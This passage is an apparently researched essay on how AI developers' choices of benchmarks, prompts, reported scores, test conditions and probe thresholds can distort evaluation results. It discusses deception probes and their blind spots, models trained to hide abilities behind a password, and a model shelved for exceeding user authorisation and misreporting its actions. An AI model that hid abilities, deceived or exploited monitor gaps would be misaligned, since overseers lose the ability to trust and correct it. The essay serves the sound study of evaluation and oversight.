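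Many Bayesian statisticians, who use evidence to update the probability of a hypothesis, reject severity as a measure of evidence. They hold that once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable those data are under each hypothesis. Mayo objects that this ignores how easily the procedure could have produced a misleading result. Both sides can still reach the figures above, because a Bayesian who knows that the questions were all familiar, or that the developer ran five batches, will include that in the probabilities. They disagree in cases such as a developer that keeps adding questions until the failure rate looks good, then publishes every result. Mayo holds that this rule for stopping changes the evidence, which her opponents deny.

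The Bayesian comparison also accounts for how often attackers would break a safe model, which their chance of breaking an unsafe one doesn't show. In an illustration by Kaur, one team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, while another would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. If a model survives, the result favours safety by 9 to 1 with the first team but by only 1.5 to 1 with the second.

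### A sceptical audience

Economists have challenged the premise that the audience takes the answers as typical. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller whose boxes might each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best by stating the true number.

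*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, the salesman does best by disclosing everything. A report of no failures on familiar questions can therefore be informative. Model A's developer would willingly publish results for the unfamiliar half, while Model B's would see about 12 failures in 300 and might prefer not to. A sceptical reader who finds results only for familiar questions would therefore suspect that the model is Model B.

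That inference depends on strong assumptions. Statements must be true and easy to verify, disclosure must cost almost nothing, and buyers must know that the seller has the information. The last is the hardest to meet in AI testing, because a developer decides which tests to run as well as which to publish. Readers cannot tell a company that never tested the unfamiliar half from one that did and withheld results it disliked. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his main model can detect any withholding. He suggests a version in which the amount of data is uncertain, but does not work it out.

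He does analyse a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported. The buyer is not fooled but learns less than he would from full disclosure. This case is closer to question time, which is short, and to a system card that few people read in full.

Real audiences are often less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to disclose information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Senders also predicted receivers' behaviour well on average. Regular viewers of question time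 get repeated feedback, but readers of system cards seldom find out how a model would have done on the tests that nobody published.

### When selected answers inform more than random ones

Selection can even help an audience that expects it. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) ask whether an examiner should set questions at random or let the candidate choose. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teaching posts, candidates draw two subjects and pick the one they prefer. The examiner knows they had a choice and can mark accordingly.

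In their basic model, each score is the candidate's ability plus random noise. Choosing the best of several questions raises the score, but an examiner who knows how many there were can subtract the average increase. The accuracy of the corrected score then depends on how much the best score still varies by luck. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten draws is about 1.54 higher on average, and its standard deviation is only 0.59. Subtracting the 1.54 therefore gives a more accurate measure than one random question would. Exponential noise with the same standard deviation has a longer upper tail, which raises the standard deviation of the best of ten to 1.24, so selection makes the score less informative.

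Di Tillio and colleagues prove a general result for a single reported score, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the noise. Selecting from more questions always helps the examiner if −log *F* is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of −log *F* never curves upwards. It always hurts the examiner if −log *F* is log-convex.

The effect also depends on how the results are selected. If the noise is normally distributed, seeing the best of a known number of results helps the examiner, but seeing only results above a fixed threshold hurts. A developer would therefore hurt the examiner by publishing only the tests that cleared such a threshold.

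The examiner in this model expects the selection, knows how many questions the candidate could choose from, and knows how the noise behaves. A 2018 draft by Di Tillio and colleagues relaxes some of these assumptions. Uncertainty about the number of questions tends to hurt the examiner, though the selected score can still be more useful than a random one. Selection can help even an examiner who is unaware of it, if that examiner starts out strongly inclined to fail the candidate. The inflated scores then prevent more wrongful rejections than they cause wrongful passes.

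These findings apply better to graded scores than to the pass-or-fail results common in safety tests, because the theorem does not cover noise that takes only two values. Suppose a developer asks a model 600 random questions and publishes the best 300 results. Model A would fail about once in the 600 and Model B about 12 times. The best 300 would all be passes for either model, so even a reader who knew exactly how the developer had selected them could not tell the models apart.

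## When the developer chooses the prompts and the results to publish

How well a developer can predict its own model's answers in a test depends on whether it is choosing the topics, the prompts or the results to publish. Staff who choose the topics know roughly what they trained the model to do. Staff who write the prompts can learn from the previous model's mistakes, though a new model may still surprise them. Staff who choose the results have already seen them, so selection is easiest at this stage, which is also where researchers have the clearest evidence of it.

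### The topics

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Anyone comparing two developers' models may therefore find few benchmarks that both developers reported.

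None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety. Developers wrote or helped to write 36 of the benchmarks they ran on their own models, and OpenAI alone created 10. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 54% of the announcements that used it described it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

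These counts cover what developers advertise, but not what they tested and left out. Baack and colleagues also excluded system cards, where developers usually put their safety results. The absence of safety from the announcements therefore means that developers kept those results out of the material they wrote for customers, not that nobody tested for it.

Later writers have made stronger claims from this evidence. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheap benchmark that runs every day, partly on the grounds that developers often publish their evaluations selectively and leave out poor results. It cites Baack and colleagues and *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that lists selective reporting among the risks of current practice. Neither source measures how often developers withhold results. The claim may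 well be true, but the citations establish only that developers have the opportunity to do this and that their announcements differ. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, supports the same limited point, warning that poor documentation makes cherry-picking possible.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also give an example from 2023. Google reported that a Gemini model scored 71.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while outside researchers measured 65.22%. Both put five worked examples in the prompt. Google published its score, so this isn't a case of a withheld result, but the gap still needs explaining. Differences in prompt wording, grading or model version could have caused it.

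*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a method for estimating a model's general capability from its scores on many benchmarks. The researchers used it to test whether developers favour benchmarks that flatter their models. They made one set of estimates from benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score, and another from benchmarks on which none had. If developers did this, the first set should have been higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

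That is evidence against a large and general distortion. However, the researchers counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it, so their comparison could easily miss a developer that withheld its score on a benchmark its rivals reported.

### The prompts

Within a topic, the choice of prompts can raise or lower the score. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure looked absurd to an ordinary person. The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants.

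The five best of the 18 models tested gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of the same question, those five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four was enough, all five scored 100%. A developer could therefore truthfully report 100%, about 97% or 86% for much the same performance.

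Repetition alone can account for a drop of this size. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Someone who will check each answer and retry can reasonably use the higher figure, but someone who plans to leave the model unsupervised needs the lower one. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

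The scores do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues threw out questions that the five models never missed, so the models would probably do better on an unfiltered set. Like OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, the questions may also be harder for the models used to select them than for others. Wohnig and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two models each solve half of a large set of tasks, and a tester keeps only the tasks that the first solves and the second fails. The first model then scores 100% and the second zero. The filter in *Humanity's First Exam* was much milder and used five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

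Google's researchers could predict that models would fail some of these questions because they had chosen the questions for that reason. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a rival's model came first with 92.4%, so the researchers had not arranged a win for their own company. Google used its control over the questions to look for faults, as OpenAI did when it chose prompts that earlier models had handled poorly.

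### The best of several scores

Researchers can use Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, to study the choice of results separately from the choice of prompts. Volunteers type any prompt they like, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. Developers don't choose the prompts, so they have little chance to plant a question.

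Some developers could still choose which scores the public saw. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the operators let certain developers enter several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of their preferred version. They identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

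Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck could affect the scores. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Publishing only the higher score would have moved the model up four places without improving it.

The reason is simple arithmetic. For any two scores *X* and *Y*:

higher score = (*X* + *Y*)/2 + |*X* − *Y*|/2

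If both copies have the same true score and the errors are random, the first term equals the true score on average. The second term is never negative, so the higher score is above the true score on average whenever the two scores can differ. In Cohere's case, the second term was 8.5 points.

The inflation grows with the number of copies, but more and more slowly. The margins of error in the experiment were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are the usual 95% margins. With normally distributed errors, the best score would be too high by these amounts on average:

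| Identical copies entered | Inflation in standard deviations | Inflation in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

A 22-point lead means winning only about 53% of contests against the other model, so the inflation is weak evidence about quality. But many models have similar scores, so a few points can change a model's rank.

In practice, developers enter versions that differ. Singh and colleagues also tried two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. When versions differ, the top scorer is likely to be both better and luckier than average. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, in addition to the 11 points of random error. The best observed score will then be about 37 points above the average version. About 24 of those points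 come from picking a model that voters prefer, and 13 come from luck. The points due to luck will shrink if people keep voting after publication.

Singh and colleagues' simulation is harder to use because they describe its results inconsistently. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. Several of them disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticise. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulation or on their motives, though two copies of one model are a very small sample.

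The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could submit models, and that running more tests than a competitor did not make the process unfair. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew about private testing. If every developer had known, the ranking would have been fairer, but that would not have made each score accurate, because readers would still have seen the best of an unknown number of scores. A reader of the leaderboard needs to know how many versions each developer tried, just as Di Tillio and colleagues' examiner needed to know how many questions a candidate could choose from.

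The real part of the gain also benefits users only if the developer releases the version that got the score. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised an Arena score of 1,417. The score came from an unreleased version tuned for conversation, which Meta's announcement described as experimental. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. They changed their rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked far lower. Meta said it experimented with many custom versions, and it denied a separate allegation that it had trained the models on test questions.

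*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of how companies use benchmarks, goes further and refers to "admitted manipulation" of Llama 4's results, citing a January 2026 interview with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. At the time, Meta acknowledged using a custom version but did not admit to manipulation. The undisputed facts alone make the advertised score a poor guide to the model people could download, whatever Meta intended.

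### Missing details in safety reports

A developer usually wants a high score on a benchmark, but when the test measures whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, a low score is reassuring. To judge a low score, a reader needs to know how hard the test was and how well human experts do on it.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked for such details in three system cards from spring 2025. They used STREAM, a 28-item checklist for reporting these tests that McCaslin and others proposed after the cards came out. For most tests, two of the three researchers judged the items independently, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies' safety teams to comment.

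| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable items met at least partly, for a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
| Human scores on a virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Example question from any test | No | No | No |
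| Full details of the elicitation setup | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would change the conclusion | No | No | No |

Most of the gaps were avoidable, since 16 of the 23 items were met at least partly by at least one company. No company met the other seven, which include the last three rows of the table. The final row matters most for judging whether a test was severe, because if a developer does not say in advance which result would change its conclusion, readers cannot tell whether any result would have.

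Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was better but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. However, the virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test than the model did.

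OpenAI's card shows how a question's format can hide a difference between models. On the same virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and an older model, o1, when each had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a version that had slightly different questions and required them to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, but not that an easier format might hide progress. It could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the card.

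A missing detail does not show that a developer hid a bad result. Google's omission of the human scores made its model look less capable than it was, but Reed and colleagues had no evidence about why Google left them out. They picked three of the most detailed cards of the time. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or had written too little about these tests for the checklist to be useful. The gaps across the industry in early 2025 were therefore probably larger than in these three cards. The sample does not cover cards published since.

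### Tests for decisions and tests for publicity

Some companies seem to base decisions on different tests from the ones they publish. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said that safety evaluations informed important company decisions, but that these evaluations relied on simulated attacks, usage records and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee thought that companies often developed and publicised safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". The researchers recruited the five through professional contacts and social media, so the interviews don't show how common it is for companies to use separate tests.

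A company deciding whether to release a model needs questions whose answers it cannot predict, because it learns nothing from a test whose result it already knows. It also has good reason to find faults before its customers do. When it tests for publicity, a predictable and favourable answer is ideal, as it is for a minister who arranges a Dixer.

A developer with 27 versions of a model is sensible to release the one with the highest score, since that version is probably among the best even if luck helped it. But publishing that score as a measure of the model's quality is a mistake, because picking the highest score inflates it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers routinely have to choose between several final versions, but they object to hiding the other scores.

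System cards also serve both purposes. They accompany a product launch, but OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes unfavourable findings that a company interested only in publicity would have left out.

OpenAI's treatment of the next model is stronger evidence that its tests affect decisions. In September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI's own staff had chosen these tests, and the results led the company to withhold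 a model it had planned to launch in October.

That proves that a developer's own tests can stop a release, but not that they reliably do. Outsiders learn about a shelved model, but they may never learn about a worrying result that the company chose to overlook. They also cannot tell from one cancellation how strict the company's standard is. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. The objection holds even if every test was well designed, because the same company chose the questions, set the pass mark and judged the result.

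Selection can also weaken a test that a company uses only to make decisions, just as it weakens a published result that is the best of several batches. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five such versions passes is about 41%, assuming independent results. A pass after several failures is therefore weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, unless the developer fixed the underlying fault in between. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. How reassuring its safety results are depends partly on what the company changed after shelving GPT-6.1 and how many versions it tested before the release.

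## When the developer chooses the test conditions or the internal probe

A developer sets the conditions of its own tests, and a reader who has every prompt and result still can't interpret the scores without knowing those conditions. A minister also answers under set conditions, such as the usual absence of supplementary questions, but does not write the standing orders or preside as Speaker.

### One prompt, several setups

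Suppose a tester asks a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The instructions might present this as a training exercise or give no reason for it, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may help in one case and refuse in the other. If the model has a command line, it can run the program and see what happens instead of guessing. A small reasoning budget, usually counted in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), may cut it off halfway. If the model's approach works one time in five, it will probably fail on a single attempt but has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Safeguards may also block the answer, and an automatic grader could record that as a failure to find the flaw.

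Extra training can matter as much as any of these. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to draw the abilities out without it. Fine-tuning, or training a model a little further on selected examples, worked best. A tester who only rewrites the prompt may therefore miss an ability the model has.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would.

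### Which way the incentive points

A developer that wants to show how well its model writes software benefits from a strong setup, with good tools, a large budget and several attempts. In a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring, the same developer benefits from a weak setup.

A weak setup is also convenient, since giving the model one attempt without tools is cheap and quick, and the result is easy to compare with last year's. Staff who get a disappointing coding score will look for a bug in the test, but they have less reason to look for one when a hacking score is reassuringly low.

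Readers can sometimes spot differences in test conditions by comparing a developer's documents. If the developer reports coding scores with tools and several attempts in the launch announcement, but hacking scores from one attempt without tools in the system card, low hacking scores may reflect only the weaker setup.

The strongest possible setup isn't always the right one, though. To learn whether a free chatbot will help a curious teenager make a poison, testers need to try the released product with its safeguards on. If the concern is a foreign intelligence service misusing a stolen copy, they need to test the model without safeguards, after as much extra training as the service could give it. AISI varies its elicitation in this way to match the skills, knowledge and resources of different kinds of attacker.

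### How far the setup moves a score

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team led by AISI researchers, measured the effect of two of these conditions in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five tests, giving each run a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens and letting the model submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right (or, on the medical test, its score). In the other half, they told it only that its answer had been saved.

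The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except for the medical test's gain from a larger budget, which is in points on the test's own scale.

| Test | Usual budget (upper end), tokens | Budget in the experiment | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
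| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The gains from a larger budget on the first two tests are also uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues give margins almost as large as the gains, and used only 12 FrontierMath problems.

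A larger budget doesn't always help, as the HealthBench results show. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets that testers already allow on them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that performance on these two tests rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

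McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. That is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but too generous as a measure of what users will get. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests.

The effect was larger for hacking. AISI measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the longest task the best models can complete 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. A developer that tests every model with the same small budget may therefore report that its latest model is only slightly more dangerous than the previous one, when the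 real difference is much greater.

Cost wouldn't stop many attackers from using the larger budget. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks required a budget above 10 million tokens. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, an increase that could take it past a threshold that developers or governments use to judge risk. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

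### A hundred attempts

The number of attempts has a similar effect on the risk of a harmful answer. If each attempt has a probability *p* of producing one and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, the chance is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A developer could therefore report 1% for a model by trying each prompt once, or 63% for the same model by trying each prompt 100 times.

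Prompts differ in how likely they are to work, so real attempts are not independent. In each row of the next table, a harmful answer comes up in 1% of single attempts on average. An attacker picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times.

| How the risk is spread over the prompts | Chance of a harmful answer in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 1% chance | 63% |
| One prompt in ten has a 10% chance, and the others have none | 10% |
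| One prompt in 100 always works, and the others never do | 1% |

Any variation between prompts brings the figure below 63%. But an attacker who draws a new prompt at random each time has a 63% chance in all three cases, so a developer that repeats a single prompt may underestimate how often a more varied attack would succeed.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two AI agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails at the same tasks and the other fails at different tasks each time. The Princeton researchers run each task five times to tell such agents apart.

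Attackers also learn from failure. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, repeated attempts at Humanity's Last Exam raised the model's score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Models can also get stuck, so the researchers ended a run after three equivalent answers in a row, when further attempts would probably have been wasted. A developer may cut an attack short by suspending the account of someone who keeps sending suspicious requests.

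The 63% is therefore an illustration, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Readers at least need to know how many attempts the testers made. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend that testers set this number in advance. They did not treat a high success rate for attackers as stronger evidence when a study left the number of attempts unclear.

### What developers should disclose

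Safeguards are the condition that most directly makes a dangerous model look safe. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that some developers publish results only for models with safeguards already applied. Such a model looks less dangerous than it would if users found a way round the safeguards. On test conditions and results, STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used, asks developers to report:

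- which version of the model they tested, and how it differed from the one they released;
- which safeguards were on, whether the testers tried to get round them, and how hard they tried;
- how they prompted the model, what tools and extra training it had, and the limits on its time or tokens;
- the most representative scores, usually the average and the highest, with the margin of error and the number of runs;
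- results under other conditions, or a statement that they tried none.

McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of good reporting in which a model scores 47.3% in the standard setup. With better supporting software, a larger budget and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. Readers need both figures to see how much the score depends on the setup.

They recommend testing models both with and without safeguards. Removing the safeguards doesn't always reveal the worst case, because the extra training that stops a model from refusing can also damage its abilities. In two of OpenAI's tests of its older o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher.

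STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could describe a weak test in full and meet every item. The standard also lets developers withhold details that would help an attacker, if they give those details to an independent body and that body vouches for them in the report. Readers can't check those details themselves and have to trust the independent body.

### How hard testers should try

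METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, recommends that testers use the best-performing version of the model and its supporting software. It distinguishes "spurious" failures, such as refusals and software bugs, from real limits on ability. Testers should fix the spurious failures, or count those runs as successes, and leave the real ones in the score. They should never choose which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the total score.

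This rule counteracts the incentive to use a weak setup in tests of dangerous abilities. In an advertisement, it would have the opposite effect, because a developer that followed it would advertise its best setup and excuse many of the model's mistakes. METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate ability if testers wrongly treat a real failure as spurious, or underestimate it if they miss a failure that is easy to fix. When METR published these guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation by them, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

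In its protocol, AISI asks researchers to choose a baseline, run a pilot study and report negative results as well as positive ones. Reporting negative results makes it harder to present the best of many setups as the only one tried.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance called AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes it as voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft guidance calls for test conditions that allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and keep costs under control, and it also covers how to get the best performance from a model. These aims can conflict. Identical conditions make two models easy to compare, but a prompt that suits one may make the other perform worse.

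*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators. It asks them to record the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, and to explain those choices. It also tells them to keep the questions they use to improve the setup separate from those they use for the final score, because otherwise they may find a setup that works only on the questions they used to improve it.

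As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the total for improving the setup, and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 100 questions, about 25 would go to the final score. If a model fails all 25 in a test of dangerous knowledge, testers can use the rule of three to rule out only success rates above about 12%. The network accepts that testers with a large set of questions can keep a bigger share for the final score.

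### How a probe works

Reading a model's activations seems to offer a way out of these problems, because a probe does not rely on what the model writes. To get contrasting examples for a deception probe, researchers often give a model the same questions with two opposite instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. They then record the activations at one layer, which is one of the successive stages in which the model processes text, so that each example becomes a long list of numbers, **h**. The simplest classifier, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

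score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Fitting adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until the deceptive examples score high and the honest ones score low. Researchers can set the alarm threshold at the score that only 1% of ordinary text exceeds.

The probe learns whatever best separates the two sets of examples, which may not be deception. If every deceptive example contains an order to lie, the probe may detect the order and miss a model that deceives someone without being told to. The developer chooses and labels the examples, and those choices determine what the probe detects.

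In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance. They noted that earlier probes of this kind had flagged replies that were not deceptive. But they also found that the instructions capture an intention to deceive more than the subject of the conversation, which suggests that the probes don't simply react to particular topics.

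They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Using one probe for every kind of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032. Matching a probe to each kind raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results, which can inflate the gain, as choosing the best of several Arena scores does. Further experiments on artificial data suggested that similar gains are possible for someone who knows the kind of deception in advance, but a developer worried about a new model usually doesn't.

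### Detection and false alarms

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that used tools under pressure. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the researchers replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns (single steps in a run), it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%.

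The probes did worse when they also had to detect concealment and equivocation. Their combined AUC was 0.943, and they caught 35.9% of the deceptive runs at the 2% threshold. Most of the deceptive examples involved falsification, so the test gives weaker evidence of how well the probes detect the other two kinds.

The threshold creates the same two-way incentive as the elicitation setup. A developer that wants to show its probe works well will report a high AUC or a high detection rate. If it wants to show its model is honest, it can choose a strict threshold, which produces fewer alarms. If the false-alarm rates applied to whole runs, the falsification probe at the 2% threshold would raise no alarm in 98% of honest runs and 43.2% of runs with falsification, so the lack of an alarm would favour honesty by about 2.3 to 1. At the 1% threshold, the ratio would be only 1.2 to 1. A report that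 a strict probe "raised no alarms" in a run is therefore very weak evidence that the run was honest.

The comparison is less favourable to the probe when a run contains many turns. If one alarm is enough to flag a run, an honest run of 20 independent turns has a 33% chance of a false alarm at the 2% threshold. The absence of an alarm then favours honesty by only about 1.5 to 1.

### Whether probes escape the problem of chosen questions

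Defenders of probes can reply that a model may have learned to write reassuring answers without learning to control its activations. A probe can then reveal something that the model's written answers would not show, whatever the question. A developer can also run a probe on everything that users ask, including questions no tester would have thought of, so the developer no longer chooses which questions the model faces.

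This is an advantage, but it doesn't remove the problem. In a test before release, a probe can read only the activations the developer's prompts produce. If no prompt gives the model a reason to deceive anyone, even a perfect probe will find no deception. The developer's choice of examples, layer and threshold also determines what counts as an alarm, wherever the probe is used. The probe will probably do worst on kinds of deception the examples left out, and those are also the kinds the developer is least likely to test for.

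A probe's results are harder for outsiders to check than a model's answers, because repeating a probe's reading requires access to the model's internals, while repeating a published prompt requires only access to the released model. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that researchers should validate such internal indicators before treating them as measures of safety. For a deception probe, that means showing how often it catches kinds of deception missing from its training examples and how often it raises false alarms in ordinary use. None of STREAM's 28 items covers probes, so a developer could meet the whole standard without reporting either figure.

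## When the system has been prepared for the question or recognises it

Before question time, a minister's staff write notes on the hostile questions they expect. If the opposition then asks why the housing scheme is over budget, the minister can read out a reply that the office settled that morning. The question is not a Dixer, because the opposition chose it, but the minister still has a prepared answer.

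Selecting the questions changes only which part of the respondent's behaviour the audience sees, whereas rehearsal changes the behaviour itself, at least on the rehearsed questions. That isn't always bad, because a minister who prepares by studying the scheme's accounts will also cope with questions that nobody predicted. A minister who only memorises a sentence won't be able to answer the first follow-up.

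A language model's answers can also be unrepresentative when its developer did not choose the questions. The test questions may have leaked into its training data, the developer may have trained it on the kind of situation tested, or the model may recognise that it is being tested.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where researchers often post their test questions. Researchers use the term contamination for test material getting into the training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer it could not have worked out.

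Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 200 questions have leaked. A model gets all of those right and half of the rest, so it scores 60% instead of the 50% it would have scored without the leak. This can happen even if the developer did not choose any of the questions or know about the leak.

Testers can check whether a model memorised the answers by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model still gets about 60% right, it has that ability in general. If it drops to 50%, the extra ten points on the original test came from memory. In practice the result is less clear, because the new questions may turn out to be harder. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude from earlier surveys of contamination that exposure to a benchmark can make a model's abilities look more general than they are, unless testers protect, update or redesign the questions.

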